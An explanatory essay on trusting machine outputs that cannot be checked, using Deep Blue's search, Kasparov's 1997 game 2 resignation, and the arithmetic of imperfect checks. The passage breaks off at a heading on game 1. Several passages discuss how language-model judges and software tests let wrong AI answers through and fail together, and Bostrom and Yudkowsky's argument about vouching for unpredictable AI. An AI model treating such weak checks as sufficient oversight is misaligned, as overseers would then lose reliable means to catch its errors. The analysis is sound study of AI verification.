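# Trusting machine outputs one cannot check: Deep Blue's moves, reliable processes and verified results

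## What is the difference between trusting a process and checking its result?

A person may accept a computer's answer because someone has tested it, or because people know enough about how the computer arrives at its answers to expect this one to be right. People usually rely on the second reason, because testing every answer would take more work than the computer saves, and for some answers nobody has a test. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with moves its makers could not predict. The same problem comes up with computer-made proofs, medical software and AI systems that write text and code. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have each worked on parts of it.

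Someone multiplies 4,729 by 8,316 on a pocket calculator and gets 39,326,364. They could check the result by redoing the multiplication on paper, but hardly anyone does. People accept the answer because calculators get multiplication right.

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that it was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. As Futility Closet (2007) tells the story, Cole wrote the number on one board, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand on another, and sat down to an ovation without having said a word. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". The story comes from Cole's student Eric Temple Bell, according to ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016), so the staging may be embellished, but anyone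 with an hour to spare can repeat the multiplication. Cole's audience did not need to trust him, because the product is the same however he found the factors.

Trusting a process means accepting an answer because of what one knows about how it was produced. Checking the result means testing the answer itself, by a method that does not assume its producer is reliable. Repeating a multiplication on the same calculator does not meet that condition. It will catch a typing mistake, but a faulty chip would give the same wrong number again.

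Reliability here means the share of a process's answers that are correct, over a stated range of questions and conditions. The range matters because a calculator that never errs on four-digit numbers will round off the end of a thirty-digit product. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to build dependable systems from undependable parts, counts only the answers that a process commits to, so by its definition a process can become more reliable by declining the hard questions.

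### Grounds for trusting a process

People can trust a process because they know how it was designed, because they know its track record, or because someone who knows one of these vouches for it. The web essay *Evaluating expertise* groups the ways to judge a human expert similarly, by checking how accurate the expert has been, by examining how the expert thinks, or by deferring to someone else who has done so.

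Knowledge of the design is the only one of these grounds available before the machine gives its first answer. An engineer who has traced a multiplication circuit from input to output has reason to believe the first product it computes. The weak point is manufacturing, since a factory can make a faulty chip from a correct design.

A machine's track record consists of past answers that someone later showed to be correct. Answers that nobody examined do not count towards it, however many there are and however smoothly the machine has run. So trust based on a track record still depends on checks that someone made earlier, on other answers.

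Most people who own a calculator have neither seen its circuit diagram nor compared its output with sums on paper. They have the word of others. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, look at a harder case, a rescue robot that a police officer might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software, and the officer cannot judge their work. Schmidt and Blatt's answer is certifiers: institutions that assess such systems against recognised standards, and to whom the developers hand over an account of the main design choices and the problems they expect. A certificate of this kind is worth as much as the certifier's own knowledge of the design or the record, and no more. (Whether the reliability of a process is enough by itself to justify a belief, as the view called reliabilism holds, is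 a dispute of its own.)

The robot example also shows that reliability can depend on who is reading the answer. The robot's object recogniser may label something "door, 100%". A novice takes this to be beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful, so the same label can give the novice a false belief that the other person avoids. The novice needs to know whether the percentages are well calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a different property from reliability, and a weaker one than it sounds. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that an observer who gives each of 20 legal chess moves a 5% chance of being played is certain to be well calibrated, despite having learned nothing about which move is coming.

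### What an imperfect check adds

Cole's multiplication was a nearly perfect check, because wrong factors can give the right product only if the person multiplying makes a mistake. Most checks pass some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so how confident we should be in an answer that passes depends partly on the process that produced it.

Suppose a process is right 95% of the time, and a check passes 98% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are right and 931 of those pass. Another 50 are wrong and 15 of those pass. That makes 946 passes, of which 931 are right, or about 98.4%. In general, with reliability r, and a check that passes right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b:

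P(correct given pass) = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

If b rises to 0.98, the check passes 931 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so 95% of the answers that pass are right. This is the same share as before checking, because the check passes right and wrong answers equally often.

Aksu derives the same formula and restates it in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a/b. In the example, the odds start at 19 to 1, the check multiplies them by about 3.3, and they end near 62 to 1. If b is zero, as it very nearly was for Cole, r drops out of the formula and the reliability of the producer no longer matters. For any other check, it still matters. If the process is right only half the time, an answer that passes the check with b = 0.3 has a 77% chance of being right, compared with 98.4% in the example.

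Even when b is low, the chance that an answer is wrong after it passes can be high. Suppose a process is right 5% of the time and the check is stricter, with a still at 0.98 and b down to 0.05. Of 1,000 answers, 49 right ones and about 48 wrong ones pass. Nearly half of the answers that pass are wrong, even though the check stops 95% of errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies how a person might test a language model's claims through a series of challenges, makes the same distinction between the evidence that accumulates from passed challenges and the probability that the claim is true.

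Researchers have measured a and b for some real checks, mostly on the output of language models. A language model is a trained network that produces text. A trained network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted using data, rather than on rules that someone wrote. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language models on another model's answers to mathematics problems. A judge picked at random passed 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for the 95% process above, a pass would raise the chance that an answer is right to 97.2%, a small gain for a check that requires a second model.

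Asking more judges did not help there, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine verdicts passed 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which left the 97.2% figure almost unchanged, at 97.1%. Extra verdicts did help on a set of science questions, so this result does not hold for judges in general.

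The rate b also depends on who or what produced the mistakes. Iyengar also looked at fixed sets of software tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of the wrong programs by the much stronger GPT-4o. A better producer makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. A value of b measured on one producer's mistakes can therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty for another's.

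Checks err in the other direction too. The evaluation group METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, review 296 AI-written code changes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. They also approved only 68% of the human-written changes in the sample, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and the "roughly half" figure is corrected for this. Some of the refusals were about style rather than whether the code worked, so part of the gap between tests and maintainers is a disagreement over what counts as correct, and values of a and b mean little until that is settled.

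The tests themselves can be flawed in both ways. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a widely used set of 731 coding tasks, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests that rejected working solutions, which lowers a, and others had tests too thin to catch incomplete fixes, which raises b.

It is therefore risky to multiply the odds with each added check, because doing so is valid only if the checks fail independently. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect of correlated failures. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right and goes through five checks, each of which passes 30% of errors and never rejects a right answer. If the checks failed independently, an answer that passed all five would be right 99.8% of the time. With a moderate correlation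 of 0.3 between them, the figure is 95.3%, so assuming independence understates the failures twentyfold. The errors that remain after four checks are mostly ones that this kind of check is bad at catching, so a fifth check of the same kind will probably miss them too.

Han's numbers are calculated from a model, but measurements support the same conclusion. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge the same true and false claims, and found that as much as 37% of what both models accepted was false. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate, so using a more accurate checker may not solve the problem. Having one language model review another's answer is a stronger check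 than typing the sum into the same calculator twice but a weaker one than Cole's multiplication, and how strong it is can only be determined by measurement.

### Predicting, checking and understanding

People often confuse three different complaints about a computer's answer: that nobody could have predicted it, that nobody can check it, and that nobody understands how the machine reached it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

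A child who has learned long multiplication understands how to get the answer to 4,729 × 8,316, but cannot say what it is before doing the work. Most people can predict that a calculator will show 56 for 7 × 8, but few could explain how its circuits produce that answer. Cole's audience could check his factors, although they could never have predicted them and his blackboards did not show how he had found them. A demographer may understand every equation in a projection of a city's population in 2100, but have no way to test the figure before then.

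A person can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. Vingean uncertainty is this same state of mind about a stronger player or a more capable machine, in which someone is unsure of its next move but confident of the outcome.

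*Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, defines unpredictability as the inability to say precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even for someone who knows its goals. The paper distinguishes this from unexplainability, a term that *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reserves for decisions of which no account can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy argues that someone who could predict every decision of a more intelligent system could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. Even if one accepts this argument, it applies only to prediction. People can sometimes check a result they could not produce, as Cole's listeners could with the factors.

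There is a sceptical argument against checking too. According to *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), whatever verifies an answer needs verifying in turn, without end. A check is also a process that someone has to trust, but it is useful whenever it lets people rely on something they have better grounds to trust. The people watching Cole had to trust multiplication, but they had far better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the work one man had done on Sundays over three years.

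Philosophers call a failure to understand a process epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of the process that bears on whether its output deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know every such element. Some later writers want to amend this account. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the limits of the person trying to understand the process. The definition is broad in one respect, since a single unknown element makes a process opaque. A pocket calculator is therefore opaque to nearly everyone who uses one. These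 users cannot base their trust on knowing its design, but they can still rely on its track record and on what engineers say, or check its answers with pencil and paper.

With a trained network, the engineers are in the same position as the users. The models that Gorbett and colleagues tested each contain between 1.7 billion and 405 billion numbers adjusted during training. Their developers released those numbers, so anyone with enough disk space can read them all, but reading them does not show which ones mattered to a particular answer, or why.

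## How could Deep Blue's makers trust moves they could not predict?

Deep Blue's builders knew what its program searched for, and they had watched a smaller version beat grandmasters. This gave them good reason to trust its moves in general but much weaker reason to expect a win over Kasparov, and at least one of them did not expect one.

### How the machine chose a move

Deep Blue tried out moves and replies on an internal board and scored the positions they led to. The mathematician Claude Shannon outlined this design in 1949, as Hsu explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). (Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the machine's processors.)

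The program lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each, then every answer to those replies, and so on, producing a tree that branches at each turn. The tree is too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops after a certain number of turns and uses its evaluation function to score the positions it has reached. This function scores a position without looking further ahead, usually in units of a pawn, with positive numbers good for the machine.

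The program then works backwards. A position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest score among the positions that can follow it, because a good opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, and a position where the machine is to move gets the highest. Once the program has worked back to the current position, it plays the move with the best score.

Suppose Deep Blue has two moves available, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

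| Deep Blue's move | Opponent's reply | Score if the search stops here | Score after any captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1, a quiet move | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| A | A2, queen takes rook | −5.0 | +4.0 |
| B | B1, a quiet move | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | B2, a quiet move | +0.2 | +0.2 |

If the search stops after the opponent's reply, A is worth −5, since the opponent would choose A2, and B is worth +0.2, so the program plays B. But A2 leaves the position halfway through an exchange. If the program looks one turn further in just this one of the four branches, it finds that Deep Blue can take the queen back. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so the value of A2 rises from −5 to +4. The opponent's better reply to A is now A1, which makes A worth +3, and the program plays A instead.

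Deep Blue's program looked further in many such places. At the end of each line, it kept searching through captures, and under some conditions checks, until the position was quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which an extension of this kind helped a program as much as four more turns of ordinary search. The extension usually multiplies the work by two to four, while four more turns can multiply it by a thousand. The program also followed "forcing" lines, where one side has few sensible replies, much further than the rest. In the 1997 match, the ordinary search went about 12 turns deep, counting each side's moves separately, and the forcing lines went to about 40.

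The program could also skip many branches without changing its choice. Once it has valued B at +0.2 and found a reply to A that leaves it at −5, no other reply can make A better than B, so it need not look at the rest. If it looks at good moves first, it can search about twice as deep in the same time.

The machine had 480 of Hsu's chips, spread over 30 workstations. In a 12-turn search, one workstation searched the first four turns, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 then searched the next four, which multiplied it by another thousand, and the chips searched the last four. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second, or more than 20 billion in a three-minute move.

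The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set most of their weights by hand. Some of these features concerned king safety. Before the king castled, the chip scored castling on each side and staying in the centre, considering the attacking pieces and the pawns in front of the king. It then combined the three scores according to how easy it would be to castle on each side and how safe each destination looked.

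If a search could reach the end of every possible game, none of these features would be necessary. The program could score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the backed-up scores would prove which move was best. Deep Blue could not search that far, so it used the 8,000 features to evaluate the positions where its search stopped, and those evaluations reflected its makers' opinions about chess, including any that were wrong.

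Deep Blue's makers knew some of its moves in advance. Murray Campbell, the team's AI specialist, describes in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* how grandmasters helped choose openings from the lines that human players have worked out over centuries. The team programmed these openings into the machine. Once a game left the prepared lines, Deep Blue used search to find its moves.

### Why the makers had to give up prediction

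In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky use Deep Blue to argue that makers can have good reason to trust a machine without knowing what it will do. To know every move in advance, the programmers would have had to enter a move for every possible position, and there are far too many positions. Even with unlimited time, they could only have entered moves they themselves thought good, so the machine would have played no better than they did. To build a stronger player, they had to let it find moves that they could not have found.

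On this account, the programmers had "(justifiable) confidence" that Deep Blue's moves would tend to steer the game into positions that count as wins under the rules. Although they could not predict how it would respond to a particular attack on its king, they could say something about where the game was heading, because the machine computed a move's distant consequences more accurately than they could.

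*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, generalizes the claim that the makers had to give up prediction. It states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. As in Yampolskiy's argument, anyone who could predict the moves could also play them. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially enhanced intelligence. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

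The principle rules out predicting every move a stronger player makes, but a beginner can still predict many of them, such as the obvious recapture of a queen. Being hard to predict also does not make a player strong, since someone who moves at random is hard to predict and plays terribly.

Arbital also limits the principle to prediction without a machine. A reader points out below the entry that a person could, in theory, do all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and find its exact move. The obstacle is the amount of work. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to process one chess position as the chip did. At one instruction a second, a person would need up to 25 million years to process 20 billion positions.

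Deep Blue could choose a different move when it searched the same position again. Its hundreds of processors worked at the same time, and small differences in timing affected the information each one had when it began its next task, so the search did not repeat exactly. Its makers therefore could not be sure of reproducing a move, or of predicting it by running a second Deep Blue.

Long before Deep Blue, *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) observed that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the program. Dennett advised opponents to work out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess, and assume the machine would play it. This method works only if the machine is well designed and functions as designed. Dennett grants that it also fails for an opponent who is worse than the computer at finding the best move. Such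 an opponent, the subject of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, cannot use the machine's goal to forecast its next move but may still be able to use it to forecast the result.

### Is a thermostat any different?

*Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's post about the drive to the airport, also gives a chess version of the example. A weak player watches Kasparov play a grandmaster, "Mr. G". The spectator can only guess each player's next move by looking for a good one, and so would make the same guess for both players in any given position. But the spectator can still believe that Kasparov is the better player, and so make the testable prediction that he will probably win.

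According to the post, the visitor needs to know that the friend who is driving wants to get them to the airport in time, can plan well enough to do it, and knows the city. Similarly, to justify believing that Deep Blue will win, one needs to know that its program is designed to win, its search is good enough to find winning moves, and its evaluation function rates positions roughly correctly.

Some readers of the post found this unremarkable. One commenter pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of forecast. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter argued that every control system is like this, and that our ignorance of how Kasparov wins is just a gap in our knowledge. On this view, we need to know that the system can choose actions that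 bring about the result. Another reader replied that this was Yudkowsky's own point.

The thermostat makes Bostrom and Yudkowsky's conclusion easier to accept, because it shows that people routinely rely on results without predicting the steps. But it also makes predicting the result look easier than it is in chess. A thermostat will not hold a room at 20°C if the heater is too small for a very cold night, but an engineer can check this beforehand by comparing the heater's output with the room's heat loss. Deep Blue's makers had no such calculation for a match against Kasparov. Deep Blue also faced an opponent who studied it, which a heating system does not. To be confident of a result, one has to know both that the system aims at it and that the system is strong enough for the opposition it will meet.

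Another commenter brought up pinball. Nobody can trace the ball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. "Is gravity really such a genius?" the commenter asked. A reply distinguished the two cases. We can work out that the ball will reach the bottom from the probabilities of its bounces alone, but we can't work out who will win a chess game from the probabilities of Kasparov's moves unless we also know that he is trying to win.

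### RandomBlue

*Vingean uncertainty* makes this difference precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If the observer thinks Deep Blue has a 30% chance of moving a certain knight, RandomBlue has a 30% chance of moving that knight.

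The observer's forecast is therefore the same for both players on any single move, but very different over a whole game. Suppose that at every turn the observer gives a total probability of 10% to moves that are bad, because the observer cannot tell which ones they are. In a game of 40 moves, RandomBlue will make about four bad moves, which a strong opponent will punish, and it has a 1.5% chance of making none. The observer has no reason to expect four bad moves from Deep Blue, because the 10% reflects what the observer does not know about chess, and that does not affect how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

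In strict probability theory this ought to be impossible. Someone with a forecast for every move in every position could multiply the forecasts to get the probability of each complete game, then add up the probabilities of the games that end in a win. The answer would be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, because the forecasts are the same. But nobody can do this calculation for chess, and a person who could would also be able to work out which moves were good and would revise the forecasts. Vingean uncertainty is possible because real observers do not derive their belief about the result from their beliefs about the moves.

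The two players also differ in what a surprising move tells the observer. Take a move that looks poor, so that the observer gives it only a 5% chance of being the best one available. Suppose that Deep Blue would play the move 80% of the time if it really were best, and 1% of the time if it were not. The chance of seeing Deep Blue play it is then

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05

RandomBlue, which copies the observer's forecast, also plays the move 5% of the time. If Deep Blue plays the move, the probability that it is best rises from 5% to 0.040 / 0.0495, or about 81%. If RandomBlue plays it, the probability stays at 5%, because RandomBlue is equally likely to play the move whether or not it is best.

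The formula for an imperfect check applies here too, with the player's choice of a move counting as a pass. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often the player picks such a move when it is good than when it is bad. For Deep Blue in this example, the ratio is 80 to 1. A club player might find the move 30% of the time when it is best and play it by mistake 10% of the time when it is not. If that player makes the move, the chance that it is best rises only to about 14%.

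So an unexpected move from Deep Blue should make its opponent more pessimistic about the game, while one from RandomBlue should make its opponent expect to win sooner. A reader of the related post *Expected Creative Surprises* suggests thinking of this as a problem of unequal information, like betting against someone who may know more than you. The only sure way to avoid losing money to such a person is to turn down some bets.

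The figures of 80% and 1% must come from evidence other than the move itself. It is circular to conclude that a machine is strong because its moves are baffling, and that the baffling moves are good because the machine is strong. Program faults also produce strange moves. If faults raise the 1% to 3%, the chance that the surprising move is best drops from 81% to 58%. Kasparov had to interpret surprising moves like this in the first two games of the 1997 match.

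### What the makers could justify

"Trusting Deep Blue" can mean believing that it tries to win, that it plays better than I do, that it will beat Kasparov, or that the move it has just made is the best one. These beliefs need different evidence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write of moves that "tend to steer" towards a win, but they do not say how many of these beliefs the phrase covers.

**Deep Blue tries to win.** The makers could establish this by reading their own program. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argues that an inspection might show that Deep Blue searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, but not that it will beat Kasparov. In the small tree above, anyone can see that the program takes the highest score on its own turn and assumes the lowest on the opponent's. If someone had reversed the two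 by mistake, the program would have searched for ways to lose.

Strictly speaking, the program shows only that the machine aims at high scores. Hsu remarks that chess computers optimise exactly what their programmers tell them to, and that this sometimes leads to play that no human would consider. Whether high scores go with won games is a fact about chess. The makers had good reason to expect that they would, since they and their grandmasters had picked the features and set most of the weights, but only games could confirm it. (An evaluation function that a program has learned from data gives a reader much less to go on.)

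The machine also has to work as designed. In early 1997 a hardware fault reduced a test chip to between a tenth and a fifth of its proper efficiency. This slowed the search without changing its aim, but a description of the intended design would not have revealed the fault.

Deep Blue's makers had not played top-level chess and did not need to. Hsu writes that because the weights were adjustable, the chip's designer did not have to play well, as long as the designer could tell whether a feature mattered. The evidence that the machine played better than its makers came from surprisingly few test games.

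In the first set, a single chip won all ten games against two leading commercial programs, despite running at 7–14% of its normal speed because of the fault and a reduced clock rate. Another 30 games followed, some of them with Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on one workstation. Over the 40 games the chips scored 95%, which corresponds to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points over the commercial programs. Hsu thought the score had no bearing on the chips' real playing strength, because they had repeatedly exploited serious positional weaknesses in those programs. Since the opponents shared these weaknesses, the 40 games tested the chips over a very narrow range of conditions.

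The games against people were more informative. Deep Blue Jr. outscored the grandmasters working on the project by more than three to one. The grandmasters' ratings averaged in the high 2500s, so Hsu estimated Deep Blue Jr.'s rating at above 2700, among the top ten players in the world. These results were enough to justify the belief for everyone on the team, including the grandmasters.

But the grandmasters, whom Campbell calls sparring partners, were there to find the machine's weaknesses, not to defer to it. When they found one, they worked with the rest of the team to describe it and look for a fix. Although they were losing three points out of four, they could still identify positions in which the machine was wrong. If they had assumed that a stronger player's odd moves must be good, they would have been useless as testers. A player's overall strength is an average, so a strong player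 can still handle some kinds of position badly.

The makers had little evidence that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, and it was mixed. Ratings from games against many opponents are a poor guide to a match against one person who has time to study the machine. The 1996 version had lost to Kasparov 4–2. The score was level after four games, but by Hsu's account Kasparov then pinpointed the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu also describes a more lopsided match from 1984, between the program Cray Blitz and David Levy, an International Master of comparable strength. Levy knew how computers went wrong and won all four games.

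After the 1996 defeat, the team roughly doubled the machine's speed and taught the chip to recognise more kinds of position. They could have made the 1997 system two to four times faster with more work on its software, but they spent the effort on chess knowledge. They were not sure of the evaluation function, so they also made its weights adjustable in case unknown weaknesses showed up during the match, and they did change weights between games.

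These were good reasons to think the new machine was better than the old one, but they gave little indication of how it would do against Kasparov, whose rating was about 2815. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2700 can expect about 34% of the points against a player rated 2815, or about two points in a six-game match. Deep Blue Jr. was above 2700, and the full machine had many more chips, which must have made it stronger. But nobody had measured by how much, because the only games the full 1997 machine ever played were the six against Kasparov.

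Campbell's forecast fits this evidence. Twenty years later, Campbell recalled being confident that the 1997 machine was much better than its predecessor, and thinking that a drawn match was the most likely result. Even before the final game, with the score level, Campbell expected a draw and probably a rematch. Deep Blue won the game and the match, by 3½ to 2½. The result implied a rating of about 2875, but Hsu warns against taking a figure from six games too seriously.

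Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that the prediction about distant consequences "proved accurate". If they mean the prediction that Deep Blue's moves would tend to lead to wins against most opponents, its makers had justified it before the match began. If they mean the prediction that Deep Blue would win the match, at least one of the makers did not predict this, and the evidence available in April 1997 would not have supported it.

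This matters for how Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example. They argue that the makers of a general-purpose AI would be in much the same position as an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but who promises that it is very safe. They say such a promise is worth something only if it comes from a procedure that never declares an unsafe system safe. Deep Blue's makers came close to having such a procedure for checking what the machine's moves were aimed at, because they could read its program, but they could find out whether it would succeed against the strongest opposition only by playing the match.

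Deep Blue's makers could justify the claim "this move is best" only in special cases. The chip held a stored table for endings with a king and a pawn against a lone king, which showed whether the side with the pawn could win. When the search reached one of these positions, it could use a known result instead of an estimate. The makers could also justify the claim when the search had followed every defence through to checkmate. In such cases the move was provably good enough to win, and a patient person could check it.

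In most middlegame positions, the search stopped long before the end of the game and scored the position using the 8,000 features. A move that came out ahead by a tenth of a pawn in a 12-turn search might have come out behind in a 14-turn search. The search also did not repeat exactly, so the machine could choose different moves in the same position on different runs. Unless those moves were equally good, at least one was not the best.

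Deep Blue could win without finding the best move every time, and so can the much stronger engines that came later. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the modern engine Stockfish a rating of 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, but argues that it still does not understand every position better than every human does. Someone who plays Stockfish should expect to lose, and someone who studies one of its moves and thinks it is a mistake will usually be wrong but occasionally right.

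## How did trust in Deep Blue mislead Kasparov?

In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov resigned a position that he could probably have drawn. He said that week, and again twenty years later, that he had thought the machine was playing too well to have left him a way out. A program fault had occurred in the first game, but there is little evidence for the popular story that it had already led him to overestimate the machine.

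### The resignation

Kasparov won the first game on 3 May, and the game fitted what he thought he knew about computers. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, reports that at the press conference after the match Kasparov said he had been sure the machine would make certain kinds of mistakes, and in game 1 it had.

The next day Kasparov played Black and aimed for a closed position, with the pawns locked together, because computers had a reputation for playing these badly. He also left some weak pawns within reach of Deep Blue's queen. Most programs of the time would have taken them, winning material but freeing Black's pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to e4, where it kept Black's pieces shut in.

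Eight moves later, on White's 45th turn, Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen by moving a rook to a6 (written 45.Ra6), and Kasparov resigned. He could have exchanged queens, which would have left him with a hopeless ending. Or he could have played 45...Qe3 (the dots mark a move by Black), let White take his bishop, and tried to harass the white king with checks.

Kasparov did see the second option. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), quoted by the forum contributor Leto in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, he says that the checks looked hopeless to him. He thought computers were especially good at calculating long sequences of checks, and he found it "inconceivable" that this one would let him force a draw by chasing its king when it had passed up simple ways to prevent that. One move earlier, Deep Blue had moved its king towards the centre instead of into the safer corner, which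 was a sign that he was wrong, but Kasparov writes that he barely noticed the move.

People following the game on the internet found the draw within hours. Kasparov's assistants told him about it the next day, on the walk to lunch according to *Deep Thinking*, or over lunch and after a glass of wine according to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Both accounts say he took it badly. He was already giving his explanation at the press conference, where, according to Weber, he said the computer had played so brilliantly that he assumed it must have ruled out the draw.

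### Was it really a draw?

Black can draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that neither side can profitably escape, so the position keeps repeating. In *Chess*, Hartston (1997) gives the main line as 45...Qe3 46.Qxd6 Re8. White is then a bishop ahead, but if the white bishop retreats, Black's queen can keep giving check forever. One computer suggested 47.h4 for White, and analysts then found that the quiet pawn move 47...h5 saves Black.

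During game 3, the Deep Blue team's manager, C.J. Tan, came on stage to announce that the team had given the machine 45...Qe3 and that, after several minutes, it had scored the move as a draw.

Deep Blue had not found the draw during the game. Its log for the move, reprinted by Albert Silver (2014) in *Komodo 8*, shows an evaluation of about 1.6 pawns in its favour after 45.Ra6, with a queen exchange as Black's best reply. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the draw lay slightly beyond the depth of the search.

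Kasparov was right to trust Deep Blue on long sequences of checks, because it searched such forcing lines most deeply. But Black's first three moves in the critical line, 45...Qe3, 46...Re8 and 47...h5, do not give check, which may be why the search stopped too early. Kasparov applied a belief that was accurate for one kind of position to a slightly different kind.

Later engines mostly support the draw, though not quite as analysts described it in 1997. In 2014 the engine Komodo 8 lowered its estimate of White's lead from two pawns to 0.4 in about four seconds, and Silver concluded that 45...Qe3 would have saved the game. A reader replied that a deeper search by the same engine finds no forced perpetual check, and that Black's best hope was an ending with queens and rooks, a pawn down. Contributors to Leto's thread followed lines in which White avoids the endless checks and judged those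 drawn as well, although one of them never agreed. White may well be able to escape the checks but still not win. Nobody has proved this, and the position has twenty pieces, far too many for the stored tables that settle simple endings.

### What playing on would have cost

Kasparov's basic reasoning was sound. If a strong player allows a line of play, that is evidence that it does not work, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the player overlooks lines of that kind.

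Suppose that, judging by the board alone, he would have given the checks a 30% chance of saving him. Suppose also that Deep Blue would play 45.Ra6 half the time if the move wins, and 1% of the time if it lets a draw slip. Once he takes into account that the machine did play it, the chance of a draw falls to

0.30 × 0.01 / (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 0.8%

But if Deep Blue would overlook a draw of this kind 20% of the time, the answer is about 15%. These numbers are invented, and Kasparov had no real ones. He had not seen any games by the 1997 machine before the match. In *Deep Thinking*, he calls IBM's decision to keep it hidden the strongest move of the match.

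The draw was hard to prove. A contributor to the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* recalls that several people spent all night on it, using every computer they had. But Kasparov did not need a proof to play 45...Qe3 and see what happened. Resigning scored zero, so playing on could not score less. At a 15% chance of a half-point, the move was worth 0.075 points on average, and at 0.8% it was worth almost nothing.

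Playing on for a draw would have taken some time and energy and risked his pride. Kasparov writes that he wanted to resign with a little dignity left and save his strength for the next game. This would have been a reasonable choice if the true chance of a draw had been under 1%, but he had no good grounds for thinking it was that low.

Kasparov's trust in the process behind Deep Blue's moves justified assuming by default that most of them were sound, and trying to refute every one would have exhausted him. But that default was a much weaker reason to skip an easy test at the point where the game was decided. In an interview with Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard says that against a human you would think he might have miscalculated and give it a try, whereas "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt."

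Exhaustion probably contributed to Kasparov's resignation, along with trust. Hsu told Spicer (2005), in *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, that Deep Blue had lined up its pieces behind a file it could open at any time, which forced Kasparov to defend for the entire game and drained him. Kasparov describes nearly four hours of torment. A fresher player with the same opinion of the machine might have tried the checks anyway. But exhaustion does not explain why Kasparov was sure he would never have resigned the same position against a human.

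### Move 44 of the first game

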